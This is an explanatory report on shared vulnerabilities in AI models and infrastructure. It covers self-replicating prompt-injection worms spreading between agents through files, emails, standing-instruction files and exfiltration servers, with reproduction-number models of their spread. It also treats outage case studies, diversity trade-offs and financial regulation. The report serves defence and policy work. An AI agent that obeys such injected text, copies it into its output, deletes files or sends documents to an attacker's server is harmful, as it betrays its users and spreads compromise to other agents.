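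When it takes fewer distinct attacks to break a pool of models, the models may have more flaws in common, or each one may just have become easier to break. In a separate pool of ten small language models, the score for breaking 85% of the pool fell by 15.0% during training, while the models' individual robustness fell by 5.3%. Shared flaws and lower individual robustness may therefore both have contributed to the lower score. The effect was clearer in 20 small programs that recognise handwritten digits. After learning from one teacher, the programs took fewer distinct attacks to break as a pool, although they were not noticeably easier to break individually.

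The language-model experiments had no comparison pool in which each model learned from a different teacher. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of sharing a teacher from that of extra training, which might weaken a model's refusals regardless of who wrote the training text. The attacks in the main experiments also used the models' internal probabilities, which outsiders usually can't see in full for a closed commercial model. The counts therefore don't show how many attacks it would take to break the leading chatbots.

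## Can an attack spread by itself from one AI agent to another?

An attacker who finds a weakness that many models share might not have to deliver the attack to each of them. AI agents read one another's messages and files, so hostile text could spread between them without the attacker's help. Researchers have made this happen many times in simulations and at least once in a widely used product. Nobody has documented such an attack spreading widely among agents in everyday use.

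### How the text travels

An agent receives its user's instructions and the material it works on, such as emails and web pages, as one stream of text, and it can't always tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in that material, and the agent obeys it as if it came from the user. A self-spreading injection also includes an instruction to copy the injection into whatever the agent writes next. If another agent reads and obeys the copy, it passes the injection on in the same way.

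A copy of the attack can travel in a message, a file or a database that several agents search. Saved files are especially useful to an attacker because an agent often forgets a conversation when the session ends but reloads certain files when the next one begins. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw, a popular framework for personal agents, through a file that OpenClaw adds to the agent's standing instructions every session. The model treated the attacker's text as authoritative because of where it was stored. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), an attack spread between different agent frameworks through saved files, so switching frameworks may not stop it.

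False claims can spread by the same routes without any hidden instruction. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined 15 academic designs for teams of trading agents and found that in ten, agents pass free text to one another. One agent can report a false figure and the others can accept it without an attacker controlling any of them, so a defence that looks for hijacked agents will not detect the error.

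Some worms that involve AI spread without needing to persuade any agent. The malicious LiteLLM releases spread through package registries. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested a program that used a language model to break into computers by exploiting their security holes. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines in seven days.

### The threshold of one

Whether an attack grows or dies out depends on how many new agents each infected agent infects on average. Epidemiologists call this the reproduction number, R. In a simple model it equals

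contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × days infected

If operators clean up a fixed share r of infected agents each day, an infection lasts 1/r days on average. The attack spreads when R, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects, is above one and dies out when R is below one.

Suppose each infected agent sends text to four others a day, a fifth of those messages infect the recipient, and operators clean up a quarter of the infected agents daily. An infection then lasts four days on average, so R, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects, is 4 × 0.2 × 4 = 3.2. One infected agent infects about three others, those infect about ten, and the fifth generation has about 336.

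OpenAI uses an internal model, GPT-Red, to attack its own models, and trains later releases on the results. About 3.8% of GPT-Red's stronger injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the summer of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. If attacks on the agents succeeded at that lower rate, with the same contacts and clean-up, R would be 4 × 0.038 × 4 = 0.61. An outbreak would reach two or three agents on average, including the first, and then stop.

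In a busier network, seven contacts a day would be enough to push R above one. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) gives a much lower failure rate, 0.05%, for GPT-Red's direct injections. At that rate, pushing R above one would take about 500 contacts a day.

The second example uses 3.8% as the chance of infecting each new agent, but that figure is an average over many different injections. An attacker would pick the injection that works best, and if all the agents run the same model, its success rate could be far above 3.8%. The chance of infection could also be lower than 3.8%, because these tests did not generally require the model to pass the injection on, which is harder than causing a single mistake.

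*On the dynamic behavior of the network SIR epidemic model* (2023) points out that standard epidemic models also assume that everyone mixes evenly, is equally easy to infect and takes equally long to recover. *Slightly generalized Generalized Contagion* (2017) calls R "a deceptive measure" because it combines so many features of a disease and a population. Two networks with the same R can have very different outbreaks if one of them has a few agents whose output all the others read.

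### The simulations of 2024

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents chatting in pairs. In the main experiments, the agents had different personalities but all ran LLaVA-1.5, a small model that reads images. Each round, a program randomly split the agents into askers and answerers and paired them. The asker chose a picture from its album and sent it with a question, and the answerer added the picture to its own album. The researchers had altered one picture so that an agent holding it would usually choose it and then produce a particular harmful sentence.

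If β is the chance that an infected asker infects its partner, and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round, the attack persists only if

β > 2γ

The factor of 2 appears because each agent is the asker in only half of its chats. Above the threshold, the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, it settles at three-quarters of the agents.

In the million-agent simulation, the attack reached almost every agent in 27 to 31 rounds. To save computing, the researchers started that run with 1,024 infected agents, although the paper's summary describes infecting just one. They did start with one in their 256-agent runs. By their formula, starting the million-agent run with one would have added only about 14 rounds if every exposure succeeded and no agent recovered.

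Random pairing helps the attack because infected agents keep meeting new ones. The researchers had also optimised the picture against the model itself, and the ordinary text injections they tried infected no agents. Mixing models gave little protection. When half the agents ran LLaVA and half InstructBLIP, a picture optimised against both still infected nearly all of them.

Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm, used text instead. Security Boulevard's *Self-Replicating AI Malware is Here😱 #ComPromptMized* (2024) describes attacks on email assistants built on ChatGPT and Gemini. The assistants stored incoming emails and retrieved them when writing new ones, so a hostile email could later copy itself into an outgoing message. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the researchers used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed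 energy company. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant, the same rate as in the first example above.

Nobody had to click on anything, but each recipient's assistant had to store, retrieve and process the hostile email automatically. The experiment tested whether the attack could spread in a controlled group of assistants. In a real company, it would stop at anyone whose assistant handled email differently.

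Prompt Infection, by Lee and Tiwari, showed that an attack can also spread through direct messages. Agents in one system passed a hostile text to one another like a virus, even when they did not share all their messages. These agents work on a common task and have good reason to trust one another, so the result is weaker evidence about agents that belong to strangers.

### Shared documents and stronger models

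*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) replaced random chats with simulated work. Each person had an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants never contacted one another. They read and wrote reports, code and notes for their users, who passed these on. An infected assistant had an instruction in its memory to send each new document to the attacker's server. The server inserted a new copy of the attack, which could infect the next assistant to read the document.

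The researchers tested four models, and all the assistants in a run used the same model. The largest runs had 30 assistants and began with three infected documents.

| Model | Chance of infection from reading an infected document | Share of assistants reached in the largest runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 60–80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 90–100% |

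Early in the largest runs, each infected assistant infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, which is above the threshold. But the number of infections grew roughly linearly, much more slowly than in *Agent Smith*, mainly because a clean assistant that opened a document found the attack in it only 18–55% of the time.

Assistants also varied widely around the average. More than half of the infected assistants infected no others, while the fifth that spread the attack most caused 69% of the infections. One document was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. Wiping an assistant's memory therefore does not end an outbreak while infected documents remain in use.

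Using one model per run probably made the spread easier. Suppose half the assistants in an office used a model that the attack didn't work on. If infected documents reached both groups equally, R would fall from 1.3–2.1 to about 0.65–1.05, and most outbreaks would die out. An attacker might find one text that works on both models, as Gu and colleagues did with a picture, but *Share-Borne AI Virus* optimised its attack for each model separately.

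Optimising the attack was expensive for the stronger models. The attack on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 trial jobs to develop, and the researchers stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. By then, about a fifth of the Grok attacks were reaching a second assistant, so the failure does not show that the model is immune. The main attack also works only if assistants can send files to an unknown server, which many companies could block. Without the server, the attack lost detail at each hand-off as assistants summarised or paraphrased it.

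### A warning that worked

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that spread by persuasion alone, with no server to repair them. In one experiment, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then forgot the conversation except for what they had saved in files. The attack had to survive in those files until the next meeting.

Agents that saved the text in the file that forms part of their standing instructions infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for those that saved it elsewhere. An attack grows if each infected agent infects more than one other on average, which requires meeting at least two others at the 55% rate and six at the 17% rate.

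Some attacks got agents to delete files or run an unknown program. Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), a Russian summary of the study, reports that all four attacks of this kind survived 20 hand-offs. Attacks meant to spread an ideology often changed along the way. One began by promoting American dominance and ended up as a message about the importance of Linux and a common type of processor.

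More capable models were not always more resistant. In the paired test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, removing the attack from its own file and warning the other agent. GPT-5.4 was about as vulnerable as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a job to do spread the attack less, mostly because the job distracted them from passing the message on.

The best defence was a single paragraph in the agent's standing instructions warning about self-spreading ideas. The researchers tried to get round it with more than 150 variants of the attacks, and according to Xakep none infected more than one agent in a chain. This evidence is encouraging but narrow, because they developed those variants against one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, using a fairly simple search.

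### What has happened among deployed agents

A demonstration with Microsoft Copilot for Word is the closest thing to a worm in a deployed product. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) reports that Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document in tiny white text. When someone used the document as a source for a new one, Copilot followed the instructions and copied them into the new file. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026, but two attempted fixes failed, and Måløy published the finding without the text of the attack. The instructions spread only when a person reuses an infected file, and Joos reports no outbreak.

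In June 2026, while using GPT-Red to help train GPT-5.6, OpenAI found self-copying prompt injections in its own models. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026) describes models copying an injection into an email reply, a file or a Slack message. These attacks came from a deliberate search, since the training goals included getting a model to repeat the injection. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026).

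Other incidents had only part of the mechanism. GPT-Red got a real vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office to cut a price to $0.50, but the attack did not spread beyond that agent. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) reports that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security specialist, demonstrated hostile instructions passing from one agent to the next in systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase and others. The second agent trusted the first and carried out requests that it might have refused from an outsider. The instructions moved along an existing chain of agents but did not copy themselves to further agents.

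Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is the best natural test so far. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts there containing prompt injections within 72 hours, but the count doesn't show how many agents followed the injected instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook for self-spreading ideas and found several attempts, but none spread very successfully. Their text-only attacks also failed on their own copy of the site, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. A hybrid attack, which used an ordinary malicious program to overwrite the agent's instructions, had moderate success with one model.

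Observed attacks have therefore spread far less than those in the simulations, which reached most or all of the agents. Some spread may have gone unnoticed. According to 凤凰网's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), the public learned in September 2026 that OpenAI agents had been leaving one another messages on an open wiki, with more than 15,000 edits. No outside attacker was involved, but outsiders traced the activity only months later.

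Attackers also have little need for self-spreading text at present. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that in a team of agents sharing one computer, hijacking any one of them gives access to the machine. On an open network, an attacker can post the same text many times. Self-spreading text would be more useful inside a company where only a few agents read outside messages and the agent that can move money or change code is several hand-offs away from them.

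## What reduces shared weakness, and what does it cost?

The measures below apply to a whole system, whatever its parts have in common. Other protections, such as pinning a software version or filtering training data, apply to a single layer.

| Measure | What it limits | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated cells | How many customers one fault reaches | A fault that every cell has | Spare capacity and more parts to run |
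| Staged release | How many machines get a bad update before anyone notices | Bugs that stay dormant | Known flaws stay open longer |
| Different suppliers or models | The chance that everything fails at once | Parts that the suppliers share | Duplicate work and more products to secure |
| Running without the shared service | Harm while the service is down | Wrong answers from a service that is up | Slower or poorer work, and regular practice |
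| Mapping dependencies | Unpleasant surprises | Whatever suppliers don't disclose | Staff time |

### Smaller cells

A cell is a small, complete copy of a service, with its own servers and database, that handles only some of the customers. If ten cells each serve a tenth of the customers, a fault that stays inside one cell affects only that tenth. AWS's zones contained a failure in roughly this way in May 2026, when a cooling fault stopped one zone and left the others running.

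If a system must survive the loss of one of its n equal units, the others must be able to carry the whole load, so the operator needs n/(n − 1) times the capacity it normally uses. That is 100% extra for two units, 50% for three and about 11% for ten. Using more, smaller units therefore makes spare capacity cheaper, but the operator has more of them to monitor and upgrade.

Moving customers out of a failed cell weakens the isolation, because whatever broke the first cell may move with them. Redirected traffic spread the failure this way in the Microsoft 365 outage. One way to limit the damage is to assign each customer two cells from a larger set. Eight cells, for example, give 28 possible pairs. If one customer's requests crash both of its cells, only the customers with the same pair, about 1 in 28, lose service completely. Another 43% lose one of their two cells but keep working if the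 other has enough spare capacity. If the eight cells were grouped into four fixed pairs instead, a quarter of all customers would lose service.

None of this helps if every cell installs the same bad update on the same morning.

### What staged release would have prevented

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 the company sent its customers' computers a small file of new rules for spotting attacks, and computers that received it crashed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had disrupted 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Mint's *How AWS‑style cloud outages could hamper the AI march*. Withdrawing the file did not repair those machines, and the number of connected Windows computers returned to roughly its earlier level only around 29 July.

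The bug was a counting error, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Rules of this type could refer to 21 inputs, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. In every earlier test and release, the rules had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never looked it up. One of the new rules required a particular value, and the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because it was also designed for 21 inputs, and four earlier sets of rules had worked without trouble.

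CrowdStrike already released its main program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it released its rule files faster, because they were meant to respond to new threats, and iTnews' *CrowdStrike promises more testing of security content updates* reports that customers had no control over them. A company that had kept an older version of the program still got the new rules at once.

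Staged release works best against a bug like CrowdStrike's, which crashes nearly every machine soon after it arrives. If the company had sent the faulty file to one in a thousand of those machines and waited an hour, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now sends rule files to a small test group first and then to a series of larger groups, waiting after each, and lets customers decide when to accept them.

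Rarer bugs are much harder to catch this way. If a bug crashes a machine with probability p on any given day, the chance that a test group of m machines reveals it within d days is

1 − (1 − p)^(m × d)

If a bug crashes one machine in 100,000 per day, a test group of 1,000 machines has a 1% chance of revealing it in a day and a 26% chance in a month. These figures are correct only if the crashes are independent, unlike those in the Microsoft 365 outage. A backdoored model would pass every stage of the rollout unless somebody in the test group happened to use the trigger.

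### When waiting is dangerous

A company that delays a security fix stays exposed to a known flaw. In October 2026, researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind roughly 70% of websites. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations to patch at once or take the affected systems offline, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. Publishing a fix can also help attackers. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) cites a Google report that criminals use language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs.

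Less than a month after that warning, the NSA's own classified network went down. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox Business that patching after the PHP alert had left some systems unable to restart, and added, "That is what has happened at the NSA today." The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", which is compatible with Clayton's account but much less informative. Once the network was running again, the agency staggered employees' arrival times in case the network could not handle everyone signing on at once.

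It was one of several large outages that week, and officials explained the others differently:

| Outage, November 2026 | Official explanation | Publicly tied to patching AI-found flaws? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12th | Dormant defect in a network fix from the summer | No, and Microsoft ruled out AI as a cause |
| Federal Aviation Administration, 13th | Routers flooded the network with data | No |
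| JPMorgan Chase, 16th | Software bug in its own hardware | No |
| Apple, 17th | Internal update | No |
| NSA, 17th | Routine maintenance (NSA), PHP patching (Clayton) | Yes |

Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) likewise counts the NSA outage as the only recent one with an explicit public link to AI. Clayton told Congress that the incidents were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", but noted that the rate of patching was rising. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that two unnamed people linked most of the outages to rapid patching. Senator Chuck Schumer found the timing too coincidental and asked for intelligence specialists to challenge the official account. The public evidence supports a link to AI in one outage and makes rapid patching a plausible mechanism, but it doesn't establish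 a common cause for the whole week's outages.

An urgent warning makes thousands of organisations take the same risk at the same time. Townhall's *Top Intel Official Reveals Real Reason Behind Recent Tech Outages* (2026) reports that Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, expects clearing the backlog of bugs to take a couple of years.

How long to wait before installing a patch everywhere depends mostly on how fast attackers are moving. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers and a patch with a 5% chance of breaking every server that gets it. Installing it everywhere at once would break either all 1,000 servers or none, with an average of 50. If the company instead tries it on ten servers and waits a day, the average falls to 0.5, as long as the fault shows up in that time. But the other 990 servers stay vulnerable for another day. If attackers break into 0.1% of unpatched servers a day, the company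 loses about one. If they break into 10%, it loses 99, which is more than the 49.5 that waiting saves on average.

If a crash and a break-in do equal harm, updating servers in stages and updating them all at once carry the same expected harm when attackers reach 5% of servers a day. A break-in is usually worse, and if it does ten times as much harm, that threshold falls to 0.5%. Shortening the stages is often better than removing them, since a one-hour wait leaves servers exposed for a twenty-fourth as long as a one-day wait and would have been easily long enough to catch CrowdStrike's bug.

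As a cheaper measure, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that companies warn customers before taking systems down for a large patch, so that customers could prepare. He said the government was not pressing companies to do this.

### One good system or several?

Cornell computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider defended uniformity in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). Many attacks exploit careless settings. Experts can work out one secure configuration and copy it to every machine, whereas an organisation with a dozen different systems has to get a dozen configurations right. Attackers would then turn to programming flaws, which every copy shares. Birman and Schneider recommended countering those attacks with automatic diversity, in which software scrambles each copy's internal layout, as Windows Vista did.

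Suppose any product has a 5% chance of an exploitable hole at a given moment. A company that uses one product everywhere has all its machines exposed 5% of the time. If it spreads its machines evenly over four unrelated products, at least one product has a hole 18.5% of the time, but all four have one at once only 0.0006% of the time. On average, 5% of its machines are exposed in both cases. But if the security team has too little time for each of the four products, and the chance of a hole in each rises to 10%, at least one has a hole 34% of the time.

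Diversity therefore makes small breaches more common and total ones much rarer. This helps an electricity network or a payment system, which can survive losing a quarter of its machines but not all of them. Diversity is a poor choice when every machine holds the same customer records, because an attacker who breaches any one machine gets them all.

One objection to Birman and Schneider is that scrambling protects against only some flaws. Windows had scrambled its memory layout for years by July 2024, yet millions of machines still crashed. Scrambling also doesn't stop a thief who has a valid key, as in the LiteLLM attacks. An operator could shuffle a model's weights without changing its answers, but every copy would then respond to a hostile input in the same way.

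A single company may be right to standardise on the best-maintained product. But if all its competitors do the same, a flaw in that product stops the whole industry, and no company had a reason to consider that wider harm when it chose. More variety doesn't help, though, if it is in a part of the system that isn't causing the failure. In Kohli's trading simulation, automated rules caused sell-offs, and using different AI advisers didn't prevent them.

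### A backup with the same fault

Suppose a company relies on one AI provider and pays for a second as a backup. Each is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year.

Now suppose both providers rent machines in the same cloud region, which neither contract has to mention, and failures there cause a fifth of each provider's downtime. Both are then down together for about 8.9 hours a year, roughly 40 times as long as the company expected. If the company also sends every request through one gateway that switches between the providers, and the gateway is down 0.1% of the time, that adds almost nine more hours. The backup is still useful, since the total of about 18 hours is less than half of the original 44, but that is far more downtime than the company expected.

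These figures cover only outages. Two providers may use the same software package, so one malicious release can reach both. Their models may also have learned from the same text or the same teacher model, so the backup can repeat the first model's mistake even when it is running normally. The company also has to check that the backup has enough capacity, since many of the first provider's other customers will switch to it at the same time.

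Payments company Form3 runs on several clouds at once, so it doesn't have to rely on a rarely tested switch to a backup cloud. Form3 says this keeps payments moving when one cloud has trouble, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* (2026). But engineers have to build and maintain everything for more than one cloud.

Dependencies are easy to miss, even for people whose job is to track outages. In November 2025 a file at Cloudflare doubled in size, spread across the company's network and crashed it. The crash took down ChatGPT and Downdetector, a site that tracks outages, as The Week's *Blackouts* recounts. A list of suppliers is a good place to start looking for such dependencies, but Cloudflare's earlier power cuts suggest that the most reliable test is to switch a component off deliberately and see what else stops working.

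The most robust protection is being able to work without the shared service for a while. Programs can keep using the last settings they received, as AWS does with existing user permissions when its control plane fails. A company could keep a small model on its own machines for essential tasks and accept poorer answers. People can also take over, if they still know how. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, warn that staff who approve an AI's suggestions may slip into rubber-stamping them. Someone who has done that for a year may be a poor backup. The government agencies' advice to take unpatched PHP systems offline was only practical for organisations that could work without them.

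### Several models from one dataset

Training more models is another kind of backup, but models trained on one dataset share its gaps. Cohen and colleagues proved how much extra data it can take to stop them all from failing on the same case. If a group makes up a share p of the population, a random sample of N people misses it completely with probability

(1 − p)^N

In the worst case, the required sample size grows in proportion to log(1/γ), where γ is the acceptable chance of joint failure. If a group makes up one in 1,000 cases, about 4,600 examples reduce the chance of missing it to 1%, and about 13,800 reduce it to one in a million. Tripling the data therefore makes missing the group 10,000 times less likely.

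The proof assumes that the examples are a fair sample with correct labels. If the source leaves the group out, a larger sample from that source has the same gap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework would need an extension to cover label errors that all the models share. The theorem therefore addresses missing information, but doesn't show how to learn safely from poisoned data.

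Training models on separate samples works well against shared failures when data are plentiful. If a model has a 10% chance of failing on some case, three models trained on separate samples have a 0.1% chance of all failing on it. But splitting a fixed dataset three ways gives each model less data, which usually makes it less accurate alone.

Retraining on the same data with different random choices can also help, but only if the training method is stable. Cohen and colleagues require that, with the random choices held fixed, two different samples lead to different predictions on a case with probability at most ρ. If one model fails on that case with probability q, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of samples, k retrained models all fail with probability at most

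(2q + √ρ)^k

With q = 10% and ρ = 1%, three models have a joint failure rate of at most 2.7% for at least 90% of samples. That is a much weaker guarantee than 0.1%. Methods this stable also need a lot of data, and the paper concludes that splitting the data is usually better.

Models built on the same base model are also more likely to fail together. Suppose a fifth of the base models a company might train have a blind spot that makes any model built on them fail on a certain case half the time, while models built on the others never fail on it. The average failure rate is 10%. If three developers use separately trained base models, their models all fail together 0.1% of the time. If they share one base model, this rises to 2.5%, even if each developer does further training on its own data.

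### What regulators can require

Finance has the most developed rules on shared technology suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks, insurers and other financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how European supervisors used those registers to identify the most important suppliers, which they named on 18 November 2025. The list has 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

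These companies now face annual risk analyses and on-site inspections. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the European supervisory staff at about 30, or fewer than two per company, though national authorities also contribute staff.

The UK's critical third parties regime is similar. The Treasury chooses the companies, and the financial regulators oversee them. The Treasury first chose AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026, then added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November. Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026) reports that the companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents. Regulators can also make rules for them. According to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to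 financial system* (2026), from 2027 financial firms will have to report more about the suppliers they rely on. This should make hidden dependencies easier to find.

Both regimes try to make shared suppliers more reliable rather than limit how much of the market one supplier may serve. Geer and colleagues proposed such a limit, set at 50%, in 2003. Supervisors also have a limited view of the suppliers' own suppliers. The EU list came out on the day of the Cloudflare outage, and Morgan Lewis argues in *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) that some companies left off the list could meet the criteria. Supervisors may reach those companies indirectly, by checking how the listed ones manage subcontractors.

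AI model developers are mostly outside both regimes. Neither the EU's 2025 list nor the UK's list of nine companies includes OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their clouds, but UK oversight covers only the services that regulators consider systemic for finance, so it would cover a model only if they considered that model a systemic service.

In January 2026, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, as JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI* reports. The Treasury has designated the cloud companies. On AI more broadly, it replied that existing rules already require financial firms to manage the risks of the technology they use, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to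 its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

Reed and colleagues argue that this is too much to expect of the firms, because a bank can't manage a risk that the model's developer knows about and keeps confidential, or one that appears only when several companies' products interact. They would leave the bank with the main responsibility but extend regulation to the developers and intermediaries it relies on. Microsoft, which both regimes already cover, helped fund their research.

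The EU's AI Act applies directly to model developers, but its test for systemic risk is based on a model's capabilities rather than on how many organisations depend on it. Hacker and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They would broaden the AI Act's idea of systemic risk to cover the failure of one widely used model and the joint failure of several similar models.

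Hacker and colleagues cite critics of further rules of this kind, who warn that duties based on such a vague idea may create only an appearance of control, and that overlapping laws could discourage innovation and make companies assess the same risks several times. Designation could also mislead customers. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* stresses that designation is not the same as authorisation, but a bank might still treat it as an endorsement when choosing a supplier, which would add to the concentration that worried the regulators.
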